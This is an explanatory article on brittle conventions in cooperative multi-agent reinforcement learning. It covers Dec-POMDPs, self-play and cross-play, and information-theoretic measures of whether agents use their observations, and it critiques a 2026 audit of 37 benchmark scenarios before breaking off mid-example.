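# Brittle conventions in cooperative AI agents: coordination that ignores observations

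## Cooperative agents, conventions and the claim about brittleness

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do a job together, such as pushing a heavy box or playing a cooperative card game. The agents share one score, and each usually senses only part of the situation. Some teams score well by settling into a fixed joint routine that makes little or no use of what they sense about the situation or each other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that such teams may withstand noisy sensors but break down when a partner, the surroundings or the task changes.

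### A small task and its standard model

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) includes a test problem called Meeting on a Grid. Two robots start at diagonally opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and receive 1 point for every step they spend on the same square. Each robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A move towards an open square succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise the robot slips in another direction or stays where it is. Each robot senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right, so it can tell its column but not its row, and it cannot sense the other robot.

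The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. On the grid, a state is the pair of squares the robots occupy, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. Agent $i$ receives a local observation $o_t^i$ and picks an action $a_t^i$. The actions of all $N$ agents form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$. The world then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, and the agents share a single reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$.

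An agent's policy $\pi^i$ is its rule for choosing actions. It takes the history of what the agent has observed and done, and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. A joint policy $\pi$ is one such rule for every agent, and its return is the reward the team can expect to collect over time:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest return.

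That is very hard in general. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that even with two agents and a limited number of steps, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. A single agent can summarize its history as a probability for each state of the world. An agent on a team also has to work out what the others have seen and how they will respond, and the team has no common estimate. Practitioners therefore train neural networks by trial and error and accept any joint policy that earns a high return.

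The definition does not require a policy to use its observations. "Always move up" is a valid policy on the grid, and Bernstein, Amato and colleagues report a value of 2.8 when both robots follow it. Two rounds of their algorithm, with 125 memory nodes per robot, raised the value to 4.78, so two robots that ignore their sensors get more than half the value of the far more elaborate policies. A central controller directing both robots could reach 7.129.

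A slightly better blind plan is for both robots to alternate "up" and "left", so that they tend to gather in the top-left corner. Another pair could do equally well by alternating "down" and "right" and gathering in the opposite corner. But if one robot from each pair were put together, the two would spend most of their time apart.

### Self-play and cross-play

Teams are usually trained by self-play, in which the agents learn together and are scored on how well they perform with each other. For two agents, self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises the return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, which does not measure how either agent performs with other partners. When several joint policies tie for the highest return, chance during training determines which one the agents learn.

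*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) traced such an accident step by step. Two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. Each keeps a count of its partner's past moves and plays the best reply to it. The counts start even, so the first moves are random. If both agents go left, each count then favours left, so they go left in every later round. If both go right, they keep going right for the same reason. If they choose different sides, they both switch, miss each other again, and return to even counts and another random choice. Deep reinforcement learning adjusts network weights instead of counts, but it has a similar feedback loop, in which partners earn reward when their actions happen to match and the reward makes them more likely to repeat those actions.

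Cross-play can show how arbitrary the result of training is, which self-play scores cannot. It takes one agent from each of two separately trained teams and scores the mixed pair, $J(\pi_1^{(1)}, \pi_2^{(2)})$, where the number in brackets marks the training run. With many runs, the scores fill a matrix that has self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. Cross-play is the usual test of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without practice together. In most studies, the "separate" teams come from the same code run with different random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared this shortcut with cross-play between separately written implementations and found no meaningful gap.

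Agents trained by self-play can sometimes coordinate with partners from other training runs. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate self-play runs did about as well with drivers from other runs as with their own training partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write policies as computer code and refine them using only self-play feedback. Those policies set the best results yet on two zero-shot coordination benchmarks, the cooking game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai. The self-play objective permits arbitrary conventions, but whether a team ends up with one also depends on the task and on what the learner starts with.

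### Conventions and the lever game

The notion of convention in this literature goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and his 1969 book of that name. Lewis treated a convention as an arbitrary solution, one that keeps itself going, to a coordination problem that people face again and again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition in five clauses, and driving on the right satisfies all of them:

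- Everyone drives on the right.
- Everyone expects everyone else to.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations, since nobody wants a crash.
- If all but one drive on the right, everyone prefers that the last driver does so too.
- The same preference would hold for driving on the left, if all but one drove on the left.

Lewis also required common knowledge of all this, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His definition makes conventions arbitrary because it requires that some other regularity would also have worked.

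Common knowledge is a demanding condition for a neural network, and perhaps for people too. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both criticized the condition, and Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation and not in what they believe. Trained agents fit this looser definition well. Their shared reward gives them the same preferences, and their joint pattern of behavior works because all the partners follow it, though a different pattern would have worked too. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) makes the link to Lewis explicit and treats such regularities as what self-play policies acquire.

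The lever game shows the problem in its simplest form. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

A team in self-play soon settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, since it has no reason to pick the one that pays 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so which one a team settles on is a matter of luck. If two agents from separately trained teams are paired, they pull the same lever with probability 1/9 and otherwise score nothing, so their expected score is 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 points. When Hu and colleagues ran the game, the self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners and failed with agents from other runs.

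The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers could single out from the rules alone. If both reason that way, they get 0.9. Against a stranger from self-play, however, it earns nothing at all:

| Lever pulled | With own training partner | With a stranger trained by self-play | With a stranger who picks the odd lever out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine paying 1 | 1 | about 0.11 | 0 |
| The one paying 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

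The chance that separately trained agents fail to coordinate depends on how many equally good conventions they could have learned. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. With these two conventions, robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

### Conventions with and without observations

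The agents in the lever game fail with strangers because their choice of lever is arbitrary. The game gives them no observations to ignore. Arbitrariness and inattention are separate faults, and either can occur without the other, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of convention.

In an observation-free convention, agents' actions do not depend on what they currently see. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a Prediction Game that can reward such a convention. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and guesses what the others will choose. Each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, and the shared reward is the accuracy of the guesses. The game nominally tests how well agents model one another, but a team can also score well by making everyone predictable, for instance by having each agent repeat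 one action forever. Ordinary teams scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it. Teams of blind agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it.

A signalling convention does depend on observations, but their agreed meaning is arbitrary. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. Bob cannot see it and has to guess, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb, or she can give up 5 points to remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Either of them can also bail out for a small fixed reward. Self-play teams learn to use the bulb and score 10, but "on" comes to mean "dog" in some runs and "cat" in others. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored minus 10. Removing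 the barrier scores only 10 − 5 = 5, but it does so with any partner who plays sensibly. Hints in the card game Hanabi can also carry an agreed meaning, so that a hint that a card is green may also mean that it is safe to play.

Alice's signal depends entirely on the pet and Bob's guess depends entirely on the bulb, yet they still fail with half of all strangers. Using observations therefore doesn't guarantee coordination with a new partner. A grounded policy works better with new partners. Its actions respond to what the observations reveal about the task and the partners, as Bob's guess does once the barrier is gone.

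### The claim and its premises

In the 2026 paper, Tessera and colleagues examined trained teams in 37 benchmark scenarios. They claimed that where conventions are enough to solve a task and agents need not rely on what they observe, training may produce policies that hold up when sensors are noisy or partly blocked. The same policies "may be brittle under structural changes to the environment", and also when other agents behave differently or the definition of the task shifts even slightly. They explained that coordination in such teams may rest on fixed joint strategies instead of adaptation to what the agents observe. They stated both effects as possibilities, without specifying how often they occur or how large they are.

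The claim combines three premises:

1. Teams can succeed at cooperative tasks without using their observations.
2. Such teams lose little when their observations are corrupted.
3. Such teams fail when a partner, the environment or the task changes.

The premise about corrupted observations is true by definition for a policy that ignores its input entirely, because corrupting the input can't change its actions or hurt its performance. Real networks rarely ignore their input entirely, and one that makes little use of its observations in ordinary play could still perform badly on observations unlike any in its training.

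The premise about change is weaker than it looks. The lever game supports it, since a team that always pulls the same lever usually fails to coordinate with a stranger. But two strangers who both always pull the 0.9 lever also follow a fixed pattern, and they coordinate every time. Alice and Bob use their observations fully and still fail. Failures with new partners therefore seem to come from arbitrary conventions, and ignoring observations is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. If the environment or task changes, however, an agent that ignores its observations cannot notice the change.

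The measurements in the 2026 paper cannot show whether a team that relies on a convention fails when something changes. They are statistics, such as the share of the uncertainty about an agent's action that its current observation removes. Tessera and colleagues computed them on finished teams playing with their usual partners in their usual tasks, and they state that the measures "do not directly measure generalisation". A low value suggests that a team may be relying on a convention, but testing whether that team fails under a change requires making the change and measuring the score. The paper's robustness test adds noise to the observations in two small tasks and does not change the partners, the environment or the task. Tessera and colleagues support their premise about such changes with an argument and references to earlier work, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

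## What it means to ignore observations, and how it is measured

A policy may ignore observations because it is designed to receive none, or because after training it doesn't need the ones it receives. Inspecting the design is enough to identify the first case, but to find out whether a trained network uses its input, researchers have to measure its behavior or intervene on the network.

### What a policy has to work with

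Policies differ in how much information can reach their actions. The two robots on the two-by-two grid could follow any of these rules:

| Policy | What the action can depend on | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, without memory | Nothing | Always move up |
| Open-loop | The time step and the agent's identity | Alternate "up" and "left" |
| Feed-forward | The current observation | Move left if the wall is on the right, otherwise move up |
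| Recurrent | The current observation and a memory of earlier ones | Once the wall is on the left, move up twice, then stay |

In their 2025 experiments, Tessera and colleagues withheld everything from their blind agents, including the time step and the agents' own past actions. A blind feed-forward network gets the same empty input at every step, so its action probabilities stay the same for the whole episode. A blind recurrent network's memory can change from step to step even on empty input, so it can count steps and learn an open-loop policy without receiving the time. A feed-forward network can learn an open-loop policy that changes over time only if its observation includes the time step or something that reveals it.

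A recurrent network can also carry out every simpler rule in the table, so the type of network limits what information an agent could use but does not show which of it the agent actually uses.

### Observation–action relevance

The usual measures come from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an action $A$ that takes the value $a$ with probability $p(a)$, it is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

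and its unit is the bit. An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid O)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the agent's current observation $O$. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

$$I(O;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid O)$$

It is zero exactly when the observation and the action are statistically independent. In the 2026 paper, Tessera and colleagues divided it by the entropy of the action to get a number from 0 to 1, the observation–action relevance:

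$$\text{OAR} = \frac{I(O;A)}{H(A)}$$

Suppose a light is red or green equally often, and an agent goes left on red and right on green 90% of the time. Overall it goes left and right equally often, so $H(A) = 1$ bit. Someone who can see the light is still unsure whether this is one of the exceptions, and that uncertainty is

$$H(A \mid O) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

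The light therefore supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and OAR is 0.53.

OAR drops sharply as the agent follows the light less consistently. It is 0.19 when the agent follows the light 75% of the time, and only about 0.11 at 69%. An agent that uses its observation fully can also have a middling OAR. For example, if a sensor reading rules out two of four actions and the agent picks at random between the remaining two, which are equally good, OAR is 0.5.

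### What memory adds

An agent may also act on something it saw earlier. History–action relevance, or HAR, measures how much the agent's history $H$ helps to predict its action once the current observation is known:

$$\text{HAR} = \frac{I(H;A \mid O)}{H(A \mid O)}$$

Tessera and colleagues used a recurrent network's internal memory as the history. For feed-forward networks, they used a short window of earlier observations.

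Describing some agents requires both measures. For example, an agent might receive a secret instruction at the start, either "follow the light" or "do the opposite", with equal probability. At every step, changing the light would change its action. But the light alone doesn't help predict whether the agent goes left or right, so OAR is 0. The light and the instruction together determine the action, so HAR is 1.

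Tessera and colleagues read low values of both as a possible sign of a convention. The trouble with this reading shows up when the action's entropy is split into its parts:

$$H(A) = I(O;A) + I(H;A \mid O) + H(A \mid O,H)$$

The last term is the agent's own randomness, since the network's observation and memory determine its action probabilities and only the random draw remains. When the other two terms are small, most of the uncertainty must come from that draw. A team that follows a fixed script does not act randomly. If the script changes over time, the agent must get the time from its memory or its observations, which raises HAR or OAR.

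The exception is a routine that hardly varies. An agent that moves up 99% of the time and otherwise acts at random has low values of both, because both describe only the rare random moves. If it always moves up, $H(A)$ is 0 and OAR is 0/0, so the measure is undefined for the clearest case of a convention that ignores observations. Reporting $H(A)$ next to the ratios would distinguish an agent that barely varies its action from one that acts at random.

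### How a clock can imitate attention

OAR can also be high for a policy that never reads its input. Suppose an agent on a large grid receives its own position as its observation but ignores it. It always starts in the same corner, moves right three times and then up three times, and its moves always succeed. Half its actions are "right" and half are "up", so $H(A) = 1$ bit. It occupies each position only once per episode, so an onlooker could predict each action exactly from the position. This means $H(A \mid O) = 0$ and OAR is 1.

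The agent is following a fixed script of six moves, and it would make the same moves if researchers fed it random positions. The time step determines both the agent's position and its action, so the two are perfectly correlated even though neither the position nor the sensor reading affects the action. Random starting positions, or moves that sometimes fail, weaken this correlation because the agent can then be in the same position at different time steps.

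Conversely, an observation can control every action and still have an OAR of 0, as the agent with the secret instruction showed. OAR measures a statistical relationship, whereas causal use means that the agent would have acted differently if it had seen something else.

### Measures of coordination

Two further measures compare one agent with another. Action–action coupling (AA) asks whether agent $i$'s action helps to predict what agent $j$ does at the same moment, after allowing for what both currently observe:

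$$\text{AA} = \frac{I(A^i_t; A^j_t \mid O^i_t, O^j_t)}{H(A^j_t \mid O^i_t, O^j_t)}$$

Two agents that switch between left and right in step, with observations that do not reveal the time, have an AA of 1 because each agent's action determines the other's. AA is undefined if both agents always go left, because there is no uncertainty to explain, or if both can see a clock, because their observations already explain the pattern. AA therefore detects a convention only when the actions vary and the cue for them is missing from the current observations. Tessera and colleagues add in their software documentation that a high value may come from "shared unobserved drivers", which would include a hidden clock.

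Directed action information (DAI) looks across time. It asks whether agent $i$'s past helps to predict agent $j$'s next action beyond what $j$'s own past reveals. Writing $\tau^i_{t-1}$ for everything agent $i$ has observed and done up to the previous step, and $T$ for the length of an episode, it is

$$\text{DAI}_{i\to j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1}; A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$$

Tessera and colleagues again divide by the uncertainty to be explained, so the result lies between 0 and 1. DAI is zero for two agents that swap sides in step, because each agent's own past already reveals its next move. More generally, the exact value is zero for open-loop teams, so a team with a positive exact value is not just following a script.

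A high DAI does not rule out an arbitrary signalling convention. In the particle task Speaker–Listener, a stationary agent sees the goal and must guide a moving partner through a channel of three numbers. DAI was above 0.15 in this task, the highest of the three particle tasks, but the speaker's code may still be arbitrary, and a listener from another training run might not understand it. DAI stayed low in Simple Reference, where a wider channel made the goal information available at every step.

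Positive DAI does not prove influence either. If two agents follow the same moving object and one sees it a step earlier, that agent's past predicts the other's next action without affecting it. The software documentation correctly states that all the measures capture predictive dependence, "not causal influence", although the 2026 paper's rule for interpreting DAI refers to "genuine causal influence".

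### The audit of 37 scenarios

For their audit, Tessera and colleagues trained teams with two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent learns with its own estimate of future reward. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), that estimate can use the whole team's information during training. They ran feed-forward and recurrent networks with 10 random seeds each, and gave every agent its own network. They did not use MAPPO in the original Overcooked, where every agent already sees everything.

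To test whether memory helped, they paired each recurrent run with the feed-forward run that used the same seed and algorithm, and compared the returns with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They counted memory as useful if the gain was statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and HAR was above its baseline.

The information measures need a baseline because their estimates can be positive even for unrelated quantities. Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recomputed the measure. Shuffling preserves how often each action occurs but breaks the link between the actions and the agent's observations and partners. A property counted as present if the value from the real data was higher than the average over the shuffles. By default, the software uses five shuffles and requires the real value to exceed that average by a margin of 0.01.

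They also measured private information flow (PIF), which asks whether one agent's history and current observation help to predict a teammate's action beyond the teammate's own history and observation. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each property appeared:

| Benchmark | Memory helped | Teammate's information predicted actions (PIF) | Same-moment coupling (AA) | Influence over time (DAI) |
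|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE: simple particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1: StarCraft-style battles | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2: redesigned battles | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax: robots with several controllers | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
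| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All scenarios** | **43.2%** | **70.3%** | **64.9%** | **81.1%** |

None of these columns gives the number of teams that ignore their observations, and the audit sets no passing threshold for OAR. In the 21 scenarios where memory brought no reliable gain, the agents may have relied heavily on their current observations. In Overcooked V1, for instance, memory never helped and OAR ranged from 0.65 to 0.77.

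A lack of gain from adding memory also doesn't prove that memory is useless in a task. A recurrent network can represent every policy that a feed-forward network can, so the best recurrent policy cannot be worse. Yet recurrent teams had lower returns on the simulated ant robot, by a median of about 1,028 points, and in one Overcooked V1 kitchen, by 220 points. Those losses must come from training. Tessera and colleagues likewise attribute the lack of a clear gain in Hanabi to the algorithms' failure to use recurrent networks well.

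For the information measures, they took the highest value among the agents, then the highest of those across the algorithms and network types. They call this conservative because a property is declared absent only if no agent shows it under any training setup, but the same rule makes it easy to declare a property present. If a measure were pure noise, with an even chance of beating its baseline in each of four setups, it would beat the baseline at least once in $1 - (1/2)^4 \approx 94\%$ of scenarios. The 0.01 margin guards against very small chance differences, but the percentages still do not estimate how often a typical team coordinates in a given way.

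### Estimates that should be zero

A feed-forward network chooses its action from the current observation alone, so earlier observations add no information about the action and the network's exact HAR is zero by definition. The reported estimates for feed-forward teams in Overcooked V1 nevertheless range from 0.10 to 0.17. On the ant robot, the IPPO estimate is 0.46 for feed-forward teams and 0.02 for recurrent teams, which do have memory.

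A likely cause is that the estimators group similar but distinct observations together. The agent's history then helps identify which observation in the group it had, and the estimate counts this information as an effect of memory. Shuffling the actions does not reveal the error because it also breaks the link between observation and action that causes the error.

The same reasoning applies to AA. Two feed-forward agents draw their actions separately once each has its observation, so their exact AA is zero. PIF has a bigger problem, because its exact value is zero in all 37 scenarios. In these benchmarks each agent acts on its own history and its own random draws, whether or not its network has memory, so nothing a teammate knows can improve a prediction that already uses the agent's whole history. Positive estimates must come from an incomplete account of that history or from estimation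 error.

These zeros follow from the definitions. Tessera and colleagues do not discuss them, but they do warn that their estimators are biased in finite samples and that borderline cases need caution. The objection does not apply to DAI, which leaves out agent $j$'s current observation, so a partner's earlier moves can add real information by changing what $j$ now sees. Comparing returns with and without memory is more reliable still, because it needs no information estimates apart from the HAR check.

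### The two versions of Overcooked

In Overcooked, agents share a kitchen and cook to order. Every agent sees everything in the original version (V1), but V2 deliberately hides some information that teammates hold. Tessera and colleagues found PIF in 20% of V1 layouts and 82% of V2 layouts, and concluded that the rise validated the measure. Influence over time rose from 40% to 100%, while same-moment coupling fell from 100% to 82%. The researchers interpreted the V1 results as a sign of rigid conventions about position, and the V2 results as coordination that depends more on what partners have done.

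The evidence for the second half of that reading is better. Normalized DAI was between 0.01 and 0.08 in V1 and reached 0.16 in the new V2 layouts, which fits a game in which agents learn from their partners' behavior. The evidence for rigid conventions in V1 is AA values between 0.01 and 0.02. The exact value for the feed-forward cooks is zero, and the errors in HAR for the same cooks were several times larger. PIF may well have responded to the redesign, but its exact value is zero in both versions, so it's unclear what the rise from 20% to 82% measures.

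V1 cooks may still follow rigid routines. AA would not detect a routine in which the kitchen's current state accounts for each cook's next move, and such a routine would produce the high OAR that the audit found.

### Conflicting figures for Hanabi, and a puzzle in SMAX

Tessera and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of dependence on a different scale, dividing the mutual information by its theoretical maximum, the logarithm of the number of available actions. The mutual information between observation and action was 69% of the maximum in Hanabi and 22% in a five-unit SMAX V2 battle. The mutual information between the recurrent network's memory and its action was 32% in Hanabi and 33% in SMAX V2. They concluded that Hanabi requires agents to use their observations, as one would expect of a game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints.

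The 2026 audit reports an OAR of only 0.10 to 0.14 for Hanabi. The change of scale cannot explain the drop. An action's entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of actions, so dividing by the entropy instead cannot lower the result. A team at 69% on the old scale should therefore have an OAR of at least 0.69. The low figure is also implausible because, for a feed-forward team, an OAR of 0.11 would mean that 89% of the uncertainty about its moves came from random draws, which is hard to reconcile with competent play.

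The drop may come from the estimator. For discrete actions, the software estimates the probability of each action from 25 similar situations, and it adds 0.5 to the count for every possible action to avoid probabilities of zero. Two-player Hanabi has about 20 actions, so this adds about 10 to the total count. Even if the agent made the same move in all 25 situations, that move's estimated probability would be only (25 + 0.5) / (25 + 10) ≈ 73%. Tessera and colleagues warn in their documentation about this kind of over-smoothing when there are many actions, especially with high-dimensional observations. It is an inference that this happened in Hanabi, and the size of the drop suggests that over-smoothing may not fully explain it.

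The SMAX figures agree better. The 2025 figure is 22%, while the OAR values for IPPO teams in the five-unit V2 battle are 0.29 and 0.33. Here the change of scale could explain the difference.

The OAR values for the older V1 maps are more puzzling, because they are all well above the two values for the five-unit V2 battle. The audit has values of 0.45 and 0.60 for teams in a battle of 10 marines against 11, 0.58 and 0.68 for 5 against 6, and 0.64 and 0.71 in a mixed battle. One might expect lower values on V1 because, as Tessera and colleagues recount, earlier researchers found that open-loop agents could win many maps in this original StarCraft benchmark, and V2 added random starting positions to prevent it.

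V1 maps seem to score higher than V2 maps in general, but this is an inference from these entries, and Tessera and colleagues do not make the comparison. If they do score higher, one possible explanation is that agents use observations to track time. When battles start from similar positions and unfold in similar ways, an agent can infer the time step from its observation, and from that the next move in a script. Agents may also attend more closely to their observations on the V1 maps. OAR can't distinguish between these explanations.

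The ratio has another weakness in the robot tasks, where actions are continuous and their entropy can be negative. For example, a value spread evenly over an interval of width one half has an entropy of −1 bit. Dividing by a negative entropy does not give a meaningful share. In MaBrax, the audit reports OAR values of 0.00 for one robot and 1.00 for another, and marks other entries as undefined, so these values are little evidence of whether the controllers use their sensors.

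### Interventions that show causal use

To establish that an agent's behavior depends causally on its observations, researchers have to change what the agent observes and see whether its behavior changes. Tessera and colleagues caution that high mutual information does not guarantee sensitivity to noise and that low values do not rule out structured coordination.

The most direct test is to replace the current observation while keeping the trained network and its memory fixed, then compare the action probabilities before and after. Any change proves that the observation affects the action. The probabilities would not change for the agent that moves right three times and then up, even though its OAR is 1. The agent with the secret instruction has an OAR of 0, but switching the light would reverse its action every time.

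The test's result depends on what replaces the observation. Blanking it out, called masking, may give the network an input unlike any it met in training. Its behavior may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the agent makes little use of the differences between ordinary observations. Substituting an observation from another episode avoids much of this problem. If the observation includes the time step, the researcher should leave that part unchanged, or the test will mistake reliance on the time step for reliance on what the agent senses. A recurrent network also keeps earlier observations in memory after a swap at a single step, so a test of whether the agent uses its sensors at all has to replace observations throughout the episode.

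To find out whether an observation was useful, researchers have to let the episode continue with altered observations and measure the team's return, because a change in the action does not show that the observation was useful.

Retraining a team blind tests whether a task can be solved without observations. The 2025 blind teams performed nearly as well as the ordinary ones in the Prediction Game, and they earned non-trivial returns on several MaBrax robots even without the time step. These results show that a solution without observations exists, but not that the ordinary teams had adopted it, because an agent that can see may use its observations even when it doesn't need them.

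Adding noise to observations, like swapping them, tests a team that has already been trained, and it can show how the return falls as the noise increases. A fall is evidence that the observations causally affect what the agents do, as in the particle tasks where Tessera and colleagues tried adding noise. If the return doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that the agents ignore their observations, because an agent that only needs to know whether a landmark is to its left or right can use that observation at every step and still be unaffected by small errors in the distance.

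## Why a team may do better by ignoring what its members see

A team can have two reasons to ignore its observations. In some tasks, the observations contain nothing that would change the best plan. In others, they would help each agent individually, but partners who act on different observations stop matching each other's actions.

### Tasks that need only a script

Suppose moves on the two-by-two grid always succeeded. The robot in the bottom-left corner could go up and the robot in the top-right corner could go left. Both would reach the top-left square after one step and could stay there for the rest of the episode. Neither would need a sensor, because each robot's move would depend only on which robot it is and which step it is on.

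Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) state in *SMACv2* that any Dec-POMDP with a deterministic initial state and deterministic dynamics has an optimal joint policy that is open-loop, meaning that it uses only the time step and the agent's identity.

The proof is short. Say the task lasts $T$ steps and each agent has finitely many actions. Write $\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{a}_0, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{T-1})$ for a whole sequence of joint actions. With a deterministic start and deterministic dynamics, a given sequence always leads through the same states, so it has a single return $G(\mathbf{a})$. Now take any joint policy $\pi$, however elaborate. It may act at random and its sensors may be noisy, so it may produce different sequences on different runs. Its expected return is the average over those sequences, and an average can't exceed its largest term:

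$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} P_\pi(\mathbf{a})\, G(\mathbf{a}) \;\le\; \max_{\mathbf{a}} G(\mathbf{a})$$

Let $\mathbf{a}^*$ be a sequence that reaches this maximum, and let each agent play back its own part of $\mathbf{a}^*$ step by step. The replay passes through the same states as the original run and collects exactly $G(\mathbf{a}^*)$, so no policy can do better.

The proof holds no matter how much $\pi$ observes. Even a central controller with a full view of the world could not do better than the script, so a team in a deterministic task loses nothing when its members act separately.

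The result doesn't make the script easy to find. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions per step, so there are 25²⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible sequences over 20 steps. A learner may well need observations to discover a good one. An optimal policy also need not be a script, since a robot that watches for walls could meet its partner just as quickly.

### What randomness breaks

The proof fails as soon as the same actions can lead to different states. Let $\omega$ stand for everything that chance decides in an episode, such as where the agents start and which moves slip. The return of a sequence is then $G(\mathbf{a}, \omega)$, and a team with a script has to choose one sequence for every $\omega$:

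$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[G(\mathbf{a},\omega)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\max_{\mathbf{a}} G(\mathbf{a},\omega)\big]$$

The left side is the value of the best script. The right side is the value a team could achieve if it knew every random outcome in advance, so the difference is the most that observations could add.

On the real grid, a move succeeds with probability 0.6. After one step of the script above, both robots are in the top-left square with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If they then stay put, they usually wait in different squares until the episode ends.

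Randomness can make observations useful, but it doesn't guarantee that agents need each other's information. Ellis and colleagues use the term "meaningful partial observability" only when one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer. Hidden information doesn't count if it is irrelevant or if nobody on the team can discover it. Their open-loop agents' wins in the original StarCraft benchmark suggest that it contained little randomness that mattered.

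### Blind controllers in MaBrax

Simulated robots come close to the deterministic case. In MaBrax, several agents each control some of one robot's joints, and the team earns reward for moving the robot forward. The physics is deterministic, and the starting pose varies only slightly. Each agent normally observes its own joint angles and velocities and those of its immediate neighbors.

In July 2025, Tessera and colleagues trained blind teams on five of these robots, with 16 random seeds for each, and compared them with teams that had their normal observations. On some of the robots, the blind teams still earned non-trivial returns, even without access to the time step, which the theorem assumes. A recurrent network could keep count of the steps itself, which would be enough for a rhythmic gait.

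It is easy to read too much into "non-trivial". The standard versions of the ant, hopper, walker and humanoid pay a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen over, so a team could collect some reward without walking at all. Training also has a large effect on returns in these tasks. The 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues covered the same five kinds of robot and reported the median change in return from adding memory, and from switching from IPPO to MAPPO:

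| Robot | Controllers | Change from adding memory | Change from IPPO to MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4, with two joints each | −1,028 | +3,488 |
| Half-cheetah | 6, with one joint each | −184 | +1,466 |
| Hopper | 3, with one joint each | +160 | +607 |
| Humanoid | 2, with nine and eight joints | +32 | +397 |
| Walker | 2, with three joints each | +452 | +74 |

MAPPO uses extra information only during training, so its gain of 3,488 on the ant does not come from agents having better information when they act. Training also affects comparisons between blind and sighted teams, which reflect both the value of the observations and how well training exploited them. A blind team's return is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a team can achieve without observations.

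Tessera and colleagues argued that memory had little effect because a robot's current joint positions and velocities already determine the best torque. This explanation implies, though, that the current observation is useful. The blind results are still compatible with it, because a steady gait also makes the joint positions predictable from the time step.

### When private readings pull partners apart

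Informative observations can also lower the team's score. In a constructed example, a lamp is on the left or the right with equal probability. Two agents each read the lamp's position correctly with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. Each then goes left or right without communicating. The team earns 1 if they go to the same side, plus another 1 if the lamp is there, and nothing if they split up.

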